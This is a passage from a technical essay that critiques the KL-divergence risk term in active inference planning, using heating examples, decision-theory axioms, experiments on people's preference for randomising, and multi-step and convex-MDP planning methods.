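- Monotonicity: an investment that pays at least as much as another in every state of the world needs no more capital.
- Translation invariance: adding $10 to the payoff in every state lowers the required capital by $10.
- Convexity: splitting money between two investments needs no more capital than the corresponding average of their separate requirements.

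The KL score fails the first condition in the heating example. If the low setting fails only in frost and the high setting always works, the high setting does at least as well in all weather, but it has the higher risk.

Translation invariance depends on the target. Suppose the target for a payment is normal with mean $100 and standard deviation $20, and an investment's predicted payment matches it exactly. Adding $20 in every state raises the divergence from 0 to 0.5, so the investment scores worse even though it pays more. A target whose log density is linear in money avoids this, because adding a fixed amount then improves every plan's score equally.

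Even with that log target, the score fails convexity. Suppose one investment pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, another does the opposite, and the probability of rain is one half. Putting half the money in each guarantees $50. If payments of $0, $50 and $100 have target probabilities of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, each investment has a risk of 0.773 and the guaranteed $50 has a risk of 1.466, so the score penalises diversification. The score is still convex in Q, but that property concerns tossing a coin between investments, which averages their probabilities, while diversification averages their payoffs in each state.

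One respectable risk measure does contain a KL divergence, which can make the two methods look related. The entropic risk measure of a payoff X is

(1/θ) ln E_P[exp(−θX)] = the maximum over R of { E_R[−X] − (1/θ) KL(R||P) },

where P is the best estimate of the probabilities, R is any alternative estimate and θ is a positive number. The divergence here keeps the pessimism within bounds. The measure considers less favourable probabilities than P, but subtracts a penalty that grows as they move away from P. It meets all three conditions.

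If θ is ln 9 per $100, equal to the slope of the log target, the maximum for the even chance of $0 or $100 occurs when R gives $0 a probability of 0.9. The average payoff under R is then $10 and the penalty is worth $17, so the gamble is equivalent to a sure $27 under this measure. For the KL planner with the same slope, it is equivalent to a sure $82.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use the same divergence in their "multiplier preferences", which describe someone who doubts their own model. Such a person chooses the plan with the highest value of

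the minimum over R of { E_R[u] + θ KL(R||P) },

where a larger θ now means more trust in P. The minimum equals −θ ln E_P[exp(−u/θ)], so the ranking is the same as that of an expected utility maximiser with utility −exp(−u/θ). When P gives the probabilities of the outcomes, multiplier preferences therefore respect both dominance and independence. Their divergence compares two beliefs about one plan, whereas the risk term compares a belief about a plan with a wish, so a defence of the first gives no support to the second.

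Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, cover both optimism and pessimism with one formula. They value an uncertain prospect at

V = (1/β) ln Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

For the even gamble, a β of minus ln 9 per $100 gives the cautious $27. As β approaches zero, V approaches the ordinary average of $50. A β of plus ln 9 per $100 gives $73, which suits someone who can influence the result but has to pay to do so. V approaches the best possible payoff as β goes to plus infinity and the worst as β goes to minus infinity. Ortega and Braun use positive values for a person's own choices and negative values for a cautious person's beliefs about the environment.

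### Sharper targets and wanted frequencies

The simplest defence of the KL score is that the expected utility a planner can lose by using it shrinks as the target gets sharper. With n possible outcomes, the loss is at most (ln n)/β, where β sets the target's sharpness. For the two heater readings, with utilities of 1 and 0, that limit is 0.315 when the target probability of "warm" is 0.9 and 0.100 when it is 0.999.

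For the room temperature, the designer can give the target a standard deviation no larger than that of any available plan. With a target standard deviation of 0.5, the precise plan has zero risk and the one centred on 22 scores 14.1. This works, but the designer has to know how precise the best equipment is, and a later improvement to the heater could bring the problem back. Narrowing the target also raises the penalty for missing the mean by two degrees from 0.5 nats to 8, which makes information worth less in comparison. A designer who chooses the target only to stop the entropy term from affecting the decision might as well leave the term out.

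A better defence is that the target may describe frequencies that somebody wants, as in a clinical trial where half the patients should get the drug. Dominance then doesn't apply, because neither "drug" nor "placebo" is the better outcome. One test is to ask whoever set the target whether they would refuse an improvement that made nothing else worse. A household that wants warmth "90% of the time" would accept 100%, so its target isn't a wanted frequency.

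Even when the goal really is to match a frequency, setting a target for each outcome separately can miss a bad plan. Suppose a doctor tosses one coin and gives all 100 patients the drug if it lands heads and the placebo if it lands tails. Each patient has an even chance of the drug. If that is the target for each patient, the 100 divergences sum to zero, but the trial is useless because it has no comparison group. If the target instead covers all 100 assignments together, with an independent fair coin toss for each patient, the plan's divergence is 99 × ln 2, or 68.6 nats.

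### Entropy as a cost of thinking

Ortega and Braun defend a preference for randomness on the grounds that thinking uses resources. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would probably be caught before it chose one. They compare making a decision to pushing a molecule into a smaller part of a box, because both narrow the possibilities. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the box takes work proportional to −ln p.

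They assume that the cost of narrowing depends only on probability and adds up over successive steps, which makes it a logarithm, as in the breakfast argument. A decision-maker who starts with habits p₀ and ends with choice probabilities q should then maximise the KL control objective, with the habits as the default distribution:

E_q[U] − (1/β) KL(q||p₀).

If the habits are uniform, an entropy bonus appears because a more random choice takes less thinking.

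In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues show how a program could save effort in this way. It draws candidate plans at random and accepts the first one that is good enough, by a partly random rule. If the highest possible utility is 1 and the program accepts a candidate of utility U with probability exp(α(U − 1)), the accepted plans follow exactly the distribution given by the formula, with α in place of β. Their simulation had a million candidates, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. For these candidates, the formula gives about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89 when α is 10, and about 39 draws and an average of 0.95 when α is 20. A billion candidates with the same spread of utilities would need no more draws than a million.

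This is a good argument for random choice, but it concerns the entropy of the planner's choice, not the entropy of the outcome. A heater that fails a quarter of the time doesn't make choosing a plan any easier. The argument is also weak for a program that computes the divergence of every plan and then chooses at random among the good ones, because it has already done the work that the randomness was supposed to save. Ortega and Braun describe a decision-maker who sometimes misses the best option because finding it takes a lot of effort, but who would choose certain warmth if that took no extra effort.

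### Do people like to randomise?

The remaining defence is that people like chance, so a score that rewards it may describe their preferences correctly. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019) model a person who varies their choices to produce the overall lottery they like best. A distinctive consequence of the model is that adding an option can make people choose an existing option more often.

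A KL planner behaves this way too. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.495 to each of the left and right radiators and 0.01 to "neither". The household can use the left radiator directly, or use a faulty switch that gives left 50% of the time, right 40% and neither 10%. The best mixture uses the left radiator directly 14% of the time and the switch otherwise. If the household can also use the right radiator directly, the planner uses the left one directly 44.5% of the time, because it can now balance left with right.

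The best-known evidence comes from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), in which 80 students made ten choices between two lotteries. Each lottery had four equally likely payoffs, in tokens worth five cents each. In three questions one lottery dominated the other, and in three more one was clearly better. The other four questions were "hard", with no obvious winner. In one of them, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with 75% probability and 77 with 25% probability, while the second paid 16 or 94 with equal probability.

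The students answered each question three times with other questions in between. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that the questions would repeat. The computer paid for one of these rounds, chosen at random, so nobody could spread risk over several payments. 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were spread out, and 71% did when they were in a row. When the students could pay one token to let a coin flip decide, 29% did so at least once. Most of those who had changed their answers during the repetitions in a row said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, often to hedge.

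The convexity of the KL score fits the details of this behavior badly, despite the resemblance. None of the students alternated between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103. For a KL planner to choose the 98 less than 1% of the time, its log target must rise by at least ln 99 over those five tokens, or 0.92 per token. In the hard question above, the lotteries' average payoffs differ by 7.25 tokens. If the log target rises at that rate throughout, the planner should choose the lower-paying lottery about 0.1% of the time, yet 39% of the students varied their answer when the repetitions were far apart, and 48% did when they were in a row. A curved log target could produce a near tie in one hard question, but with a slope this steep, near ties in all four would be a remarkable coincidence.

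Agranov and Ortoleva also found that students who varied their answers were more likely to show the Allais pattern, which a KL planner can't show in its standard form.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue that most inconsistency comes from noise. People make more errors when two options are close in value, as they do when judging which of two lines is longer. In the original experiment, the hard questions also had very small differences in utility. The researchers therefore added 30 questions with intermediate differences and used a separate set of 20 to estimate each person's utility function. With these changes, people chose less consistently when the difference in utility was smaller.

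Two of their results bear directly on the KL score. Participants chose a free randomising device more readily when the options were close in value, but the proportions they chose did not match those in their repeated choices. A KL planner should use the same proportions either way, because both produce the same forecast. In another experiment, people chose a coin flip that cost money only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never chose it. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the payoffs, people tossed a free coin more often, but this doesn't distinguish between the theories. Halving the payoffs brings the options closer in value, which should increase noise, and it also makes a KL planner's entropy bonus larger relative to the money.

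Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran the sharpest test, with 900 participants. Each person first mixed two lotteries, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other, or skipped the question. Later they could mix one of the original lotteries with their mixture. Someone who likes their mixture best should put all the weight on it. A KL planner should do the same, because the best of a large set of forecasts is still the best of a smaller set that contains it. Someone whose 70% only reflects a noisy preference for the first lottery should lean towards that lottery again.

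Participants skipped 10% to 15% of the questions, and about half of their answers put everything on one lottery. Among the true mixtures, fewer than 15% fitted a strict preference for mixing, while 75% to 80% fitted noisy choice. Noisy choice is easier to fit because it allows about half of the possible answers, but strict preference also did worse than chance. Participants set the weights in steps of ten percentage points, and Adeney counted a weight of 90% or 100% on the mixture as fitting strict preference, so random answers would have fitted it about 18% of the time.

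Some people mix options even when one is plainly worse. Adeney cites a 2024 experiment by John Rehbeck and a colleague in which people could mix two amounts of money, and over 70% of the mixtures they made gave some probability to the smaller amount. A KL planner would do the same. But the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment almost never mixed in such cases, so this behavior may depend on whether people have to pick an option or build a mixture.

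In other experiments, people clearly mix, but not in the pattern the KL score predicts. The overview by Agranov and Ortoleva describes people who chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, they wanted to randomise when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12. The middle of that range is below the gamble's expected value of $10, which suggests some aversion to risk, whereas a KL planner with a log target linear in money would favour the gamble even over a sure $10. Early results in the same overview suggest that people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses, but the KL score's entropy bonus is the same for both.

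### Probability matching and surprise

When one option pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, probability matching lowers the chance of a payout from 90% to 82%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this may be worthwhile where payouts change over time, because the extra exploration helps people notice the changes. But an expected utility maximiser that knows the payouts may change has the same reason to try the worse option occasionally.

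A study by Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen, described in the 2022 overview, removed most of this excuse. People made the same choice 20 times and were paid for one of them, selected at random. Many mixed their choices even when one option dominated, and those who mixed in one kind of task tended to mix in others. In another version, people learned after each choice whether it was the paid one and stopped once it was. Mixing then fell substantially in the tasks with a dominant option but not in the others. A KL planner that sticks to its plan should mix equally in both versions, because the chances of each payment are the same. The fall suggests that some of the matching came from treating the 20 repeated choices as a portfolio.

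Large financial incentives, regular feedback and long training also reduce matching. When David Shanks and colleagues provided all three in a task of this kind in 2002, large proportions of people learned to choose the better option every time. If people matched because they really preferred a spread of outcomes, higher payments might still reduce matching, but feedback and practice should not.

Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues made the most direct case for the entropy term in 2015. They gave people simple choices between two options and reported that a surprise-minimising model explained the choices better than a utility-maximising one. In their account, people want both valuable outcomes and high entropy over outcomes, which the researchers describe as keeping options open. They found the same attraction to entropy in a control task without explicit utilities.

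The result supports the KL score, but "keeping options open" is a doubtful explanation for it. Someone who faces four equally likely outcomes instead of one has more uncertainty but no more choices, because chance selects the outcome. Curiosity about an unpredictable outcome would also make people choose variety, especially in a task with nothing else at stake.

In *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared active inference with reinforcement learning in a game about finding apples. Each of the 25 participants played 120 rounds while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random, and in some rounds participants could give a ranger one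 apple to reveal it.

Active inference fitted the choices better than two reinforcement learning models, and participants asked the ranger much more often than not. But an expected utility maximiser who wants apples would ask as well. If the contexts are equally likely, someone who asks can expect (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples a round, against 6 for someone who doesn't.

The study also uses "risk" for uncertainty about hidden states, so it did not test the divergence from forecast to target. Its active inference model adds separately weighted terms for information about the reward probabilities, information about the context, and expected utility. In the reviews published with the first version of *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk In Human Decision-Making*, one reviewer called the central claim "unvalidated" and asked for a broader comparison of models and a check that the data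 could distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues then added the second reinforcement learning model and a penalty for extra parameters. In its assessment of the revised version, the journal still calls the data "useful but incomplete", citing the lack of model validation and problems with multiple comparisons in the brain recordings.

One part of the experiment comes close to testing the entropy term. Without the ranger's help, both paths offer an average of 6 apples, but the risky path's outcome has an entropy of 1.52 nats and the safe path's has zero. A KL planner with a log target linear in apples would clearly prefer the risky path. Participants chose the two about equally often, so either they were not attracted to entropy or the attraction was weak enough for ordinary caution to cancel it.

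## Planning several steps ahead

A day-long heating plan needs a forecast for every hour. In the usual active inference procedure, the planner lists the possible sequences of actions and, for each one, forecasts the state or reading at every time step, carrying its beliefs forward from one step to the next. It computes the divergence from forecast to target at each step, adds up the results for each sequence and uses the totals to choose an action. It then observes what happens and repeats the process.

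Da Costa and colleagues describe a shortcut in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. The planner can drop a sequence partway through once its running total is well above the lowest total so far. This is safe because a divergence is never negative, so the running total can never fall.

### Adding up the steps

Da Costa and colleagues treat the sum as an approximation. Their exact score is the divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories. To see what the sum leaves out, take two steps and a target that factorises over time, so that C(s₁,s₂) = C(s₁)C(s₂). The ratio of forecast to target is then

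Q(s₁,s₂)/(C(s₁)C(s₂)) = Q(s₁)/C(s₁) × Q(s₂)/C(s₂) × Q(s₁,s₂)/(Q(s₁)Q(s₂)).

Taking logarithms and averaging under the forecast gives

joint divergence = KL(Q(s₁)||C(s₁)) + KL(Q(s₂)||C(s₂)) + I(s₁;s₂).

The last term is the mutual information between the steps, which measures how much the state at one step reveals about the state at the other. It is zero when the two states are independent and positive otherwise.

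Leaving it out can change which plan is chosen. Suppose the household wants warmth with probability 0.9 in each of two hours. It can use a boiler that works all evening with probability 0.9 and otherwise not at all, or a heater that works in each hour with probability 0.75, independently of the other hour.

| Plan | Sum of the two risks | Mutual information | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
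| Heater | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |

The boiler scores better on the sum, but the heater scores better on the joint divergence. Multiplying the two hourly targets gives two cold hours in a row a probability of only 1%, whereas with the boiler the probability is 10%. But the household may not have meant the hours to be independent. If it has no view on how they should be related, the sum is closer to what it wants. In the clinical trial where one coin toss settled the treatment of all 100 patients, the whole problem was the dependence between their treatments, which the sum does not measure.

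### Fixed sequences and plans that respond

A more serious limitation is that a fixed sequence of actions cannot change in response to what happens along the way. Nuijten and de Vries give the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. Suppose each passage is equally likely to be blocked, and a longer route gets the traveller to the destination on time with probability 0.75. The plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each succeed half the time, so a planner that compares fixed sequences takes the longer route. However, a traveller who enters the short route and then takes whichever passage is open always succeeds.

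Replanning after every step does not fix this. The planner would choose the open passage if it reached the junction, but its scores at the start do not account for that choice, so it never enters.

This is why the standard scheme earns the highest possible expected reward only when it plans one step ahead (Theorem 15 in Da Costa and colleagues' paper). Like Torresan and colleagues' agents, the scheme gives each action sequence a weight of exp(−G) and takes the action whose sequences have the highest total weight. The theorem assumes known transition probabilities and a target that becomes infinitely sharp.

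Da Costa and colleagues attribute the failure over longer horizons to the scheme counting continuations the planner would never choose. That is a real fault at moderate values of β. As β grows, the best sequence outweighs all the others, and the remaining fault is that the planner cannot adapt its later actions to the results of earlier ones. It finds the best fixed sequence, which in the example succeeds 75% of the time when 100% is possible. If every action had only one possible result, a fixed sequence would do as well as a plan that adapts.

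The remedy is a recursive score, known as "sophisticated inference":

G(a|s) = KL(Q(s′|s,a)||C) + the average over s′ of the lowest G(a′|s′).

At the last step there is no second term, so the planner can find the best action in every state directly. It then uses the scores it has just computed to do the same for the previous step, and continues back to the present. Backward induction, the standard method for maximising reward over a finite number of steps, works in the same order. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1913 to analyse chess.

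Da Costa and colleagues show in Theorem 16 that, as the target becomes infinitely sharp, the recursive scheme matches backward induction on any finite horizon. The last step is a one-step choice, so with a large enough β the planner chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. At the step before, the planner adds the immediate reward to the best reward it can obtain afterwards, and the same argument applies to each earlier step.

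The result also holds for hidden states if the planner's beliefs are exact. The published version of sophisticated inference approximates those beliefs, so its reward depends on the approximation. Da Costa and colleagues expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks, but they base this on the proofs and report no experiment.

The last line of the printed expansion of the recursive score can mislead a programmer, because it replaces the step-by-step sum with the divergence of a whole trajectory under actions fixed in advance, averaged over those actions. If the target probability of arriving on time is 0.9, the last step should add 0.105 nats for a traveller who takes the open passage. The printed line gives 1.204 nats because it again counts the chance of walking into the obstacle.

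*Sophisticated Inference* illustrates the scheme with a game in which either the left or the right arm wins and the other loses. Pulling a central arm shows which one wins, but a player who has pulled the left or right arm cannot switch. Every fixed sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so the paper says that the game confounds agents who follow Bayesian decision theory. But an expected utility maximiser whose plan can depend on what it observes pulls the central arm, then the winning one, as one would expect from Good's theorem on the value of information.

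The information term gives a planner with fixed sequences only a limited reason to pull the central arm. Learning which arm wins is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is 0.315 units of utility when β is ln 9. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a fourth arm always yields 0.33. This planner takes the 0.33, although the central arm leads to a certain win.

### Changing the plan halfway

Both theorems concern very sharp targets. With a softer target, a planner can prefer one plan at the start and a different one partway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

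Suppose the first step lands the planner on the left or the right with equal chance. Left then leads surely to a warm room and right to a cold one, and the target for the final reading is one half for each. The overall forecast matches the target exactly, so its divergence is 0. But once the planner knows it is on the left, it forecasts certain warmth, which has a divergence of 0.693. The right side gives the same number. In general,

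average of KL(Q(s₂|s₁)||C) = KL(Q(s₂)||C) + I(s₁;s₂),

and here the mutual information is ln 2.

Now let the planner toss a slightly biased coin halfway, which makes the room warm with probability 0.6 from either side.

| When the planner compares | Staying on course | Tossing the coin |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.020 |
| Halfway | 0.693 | 0.020 |

At the start it plans to stay on course. Halfway there, it tosses the coin.

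Economists call this dynamic inconsistency and have long debated whether anyone who departs from expected utility must show it. Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a person who carries out their plans, and who at each point considers only what can still happen, has to obey the independence axiom. The KL score breaks that axiom, so a planner using it must either sometimes abandon its plans or consider outcomes that can no longer happen.

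Mark Machina replied in 1989 that it is reasonable to give up the second. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either one. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother should toss again, by her own preferences. She answers that he has had his chance, since the toss he lost is part of what makes the result fair.

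A planner can follow the mother's example by continuing to score the whole forecast it had at the start, including the branch it did not reach. To do this, it must remember everything that might have happened. On the left, staying on course keeps the overall chance of warmth at 50% and scores 0. Tossing the coin there would lower that chance to 30% and score 0.082, so the planner stays on course.

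A planner can also predict its change of mind and plan around it. In this case, it predicts that it will toss the coin, so it expects a score of 0.020. It would score better if tossing the coin were not an option.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives general conditions under which planning backwards works. Some summary of the past must be enough to predict the next state, and the return must build up step by step. The method of averaging over uncertainty must also give the same answer whether we evaluate a two-stage gamble all at once or evaluate each second stage first and then combine the results. An ordinary average meets this last condition, but the divergence of the final forecast does not, since it can be 0 when calculated all at once and 0.693 when calculated by stages.

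The joint divergence avoids the problem when the target factorises over time, because it splits into

KL(Q(s₁)||C(s₁)) + the average over s₁ of KL(Q(s₂|s₁)||C(s₂)).

The second part already scores the last step as the planner will score it on reaching the middle. Staying on course therefore scores 0.693 from the start, and the planner always intends to toss the coin. Fully probabilistic design scores complete behaviours in this way, so it can work backwards. In the version that Garrabé and Russo describe, each step passes back a number γ for every state, and −ln γ is the lowest divergence the planner can achieve from that state onwards.

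This consistency has a drawback, because the score now depends on when the random choices are made. If the target also gives left and right one half each, a single toss at the start that decides every step scores 0.693, while a fresh toss at each step scores 0. A household that only wants even odds at the end must therefore still toss a coin at every step to score 0.

A planner with a random decision rule must also act on its first draw. In the earlier example, where the best rule ran the heater 72% of the time, the rule as a whole scores 0.456. Once the planner has drawn an action, carrying it out scores 0.785 for "low" and 1.726 for "off". Both are worse than the 0.456 for drawing again, so a program that recomputed its score after every draw would keep redrawing and never act.

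### Matching the states a planner visits

A target C can also describe how a planner should divide its time. Suppose the household wants to use its left radiator for a third of the hours and its right one for the rest, to even out the wear. The visit distribution, d, gives the expected share of time in each state. With a fixed reward r, the average reward Σ d(s)r(s) is linear in d, whereas the divergence KL(d||C) is convex in d but not linear.

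Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study this kind of goal. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A convex MDP replaces the average reward with a convex function of the visits. (The visits in the paper are to pairs of states and actions, so a reward can depend on the action too.)

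Zahavy and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed reward has the same solutions as such a goal. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best rules never randomises, but for some convex goals all the best rules randomise. If the household looks only at which radiator is on now, it has four rules that never randomise: always left, always right, never switch, and switch every hour. These use the left radiator all, none or half of the time. Choosing left at random one hour in three meets the target, but under any fixed reward, one of the four rules earns at least as much. The same reasoning showed that no pair of utilities could make an even split between drug and placebo the only best choice.

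A reward that changes during training can solve the problem. Zahavy and colleagues set up a game in which one player chooses the reward and the other finds the best rule for it. For the KL divergence, a suitable reward for state s is

ln C(s) − ln d(s),

where d is the average of the visits so far. If the household has used each radiator half the time, left has a reward of −0.405 and right 0.288, so the next rule is "always right". Once right becomes too common, its reward falls. After K rounds, the average visits are within a multiple of 1/√K of the best possible score, although each round's rule may be far from the target. The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded. ln d is not bounded when the planner has yet to visit a state, so a program needs to start with a small positive count for each one.

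*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lisa Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines the target over the states that a policy visits within an episode of fixed length. It notes that, without the entropy term, the policy heads for the most probable state in the target. The household would then always use the right radiator.

Wei presents this objective as equivalent to the recursive form of expected free energy when the planner sees the state. The derivation replaces the overall probability of the next state with its probability given the previous state and action. These differ, and the gap between the two scores is again a mutual information, this time between each state and the state and action before it. The radiators show how much it can matter:

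| Rule | Divergence of visits | Recursive score per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Left at random, one hour in three | 0 | 0.637 |
| Always right | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The result of switching on a radiator is certain, so the recursive score does not reward variety and favours "always right". Its penalty for each step, ln(Q(s′|s,a)/C(s′)), does not depend on how often the planner visits each state. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can therefore minimise it as a fixed penalty, but doing so will not make the planner match the target.

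A target for how often each state is visited also does not specify the order of the visits. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that two different policies can have identical state distributions. Using the left radiator for four months and then the right for eight gives each the same share of time as switching every few hours in a one-to-two ratio.

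### One run or many

The visit distribution is an average over possible runs, so it can match the target exactly even when every run misses it. Suppose the household picks left with probability one third on the first day and never switches. The expected shares match the target, but a run's divergence is 1.099 if the household picked left and 0.405 otherwise, with an average of 0.637 across runs.

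Remembering the past doesn't help a planner if only expected visits matter. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) cites a standard result that any rule that uses history has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected visits. In state s, the counterpart takes action a with probability d(s,a)/d(s), where d denotes expected visits.

Mirco Mutti and colleagues argue in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this changes when performance in a single run matters. If the household chooses at random, independently each hour, for 12 hours, it uses the left radiator for exactly four hours only 24% of the time, and the actual shares diverge from the target by 0.044 on average. A rule that keeps count and uses the left radiator every third hour always has zero divergence.

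Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for one run with the best policy for infinitely many runs in three small tasks. One was a 12-step imitation task in which the expert split its time one third to two thirds. The other two involved exploring and avoiding bad returns. They found that a policy optimised for infinitely many runs can do worse in a single run. In the six-step exploration task, the best single-run policy based its actions on what had happened so far and never randomised.

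Scoring single runs also turns the goal back into an expected utility, because every complete run has its own score, the divergence of its actual shares from the preferred ones. The household can include the count so far in the state, give a reward only at the end and work backwards. A plan that is best at the start then remains best halfway through. The state is larger, but for two radiators over 12 hours it needs only one extra number between 0 and 12.

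### The amount of computing

If a heater has three settings and one is chosen each hour, there are about 282 billion possible sequences of settings over 24 hours. Sophisticated inference searches a tree that also branches on what the planner observes, so two possible readings an hour raise the number of paths to nearly five quintillion. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes this as a worse "curse of dimensionality" and uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and stores the results. If the room has two visible states, this requires only 144 scores, one for each combination of hour, setting and state.

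Hidden states make this harder because the planner has to work with beliefs, which can take infinitely many values. *Sophisticated Inference* keeps the search manageable by following only paths that are probable enough. With a second agent, the search tree in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) alternates between the two agents' actions, and the planner has to consider what each agent might observe.

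*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) adapts the recursive score to a type of planning problem in which the reward can depend on beliefs as well as states. Rewarding information gain requires this dependence on beliefs, because the same reading is worth more to a planner that is less sure of the state.

Nuijten and de Vries argue that the main advantage of sophisticated inference is that later actions can depend on later events, and that this does not require a tree. Their planner computes a joint distribution q over future states and actions. The probability of action u in state x at a given step is q(u,x)/q(x).

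Their maze shows why this dependence matters. After consulting the cue, the agent lands on one of five squares at random, so a move fixed in advance reaches the goal one time in five. With a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for any other square, that move averages −0.6, compared with 0.33 for the safe exit. An agent that sees where it has landed before choosing its move can always get 1. Both sophisticated inference and the new method solved the maze, though Nuijten and de Vries do not claim that the two always behave alike.

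In their 2025 derivation of expected free energy, de Vries and colleagues give a practical reason for replacing the search with inference of this kind. Their program passes messages between parts of the model and gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) extends the approach to a planner that has to learn how its sensors work and what its actions do. To keep the calculation simple, each future step starts from a separate copy of the planner's present beliefs about the model, so the planner expects to learn the same thing again at every step. For the coin of unknown bias, the first toss gives 0.193 nats of information and two tosses together give 0.330. With separate copies, the planner would count 0.386 for the two tosses. Planning again after each real observation limits the error.

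In Waldeck's two grid worlds, only a planner that learned the model could find the safe route. The new method reached the goal in every episode, and so did a planner that scored every sequence individually. Message-passing planners without the full set of information terms either stopped improving or took a risky route.
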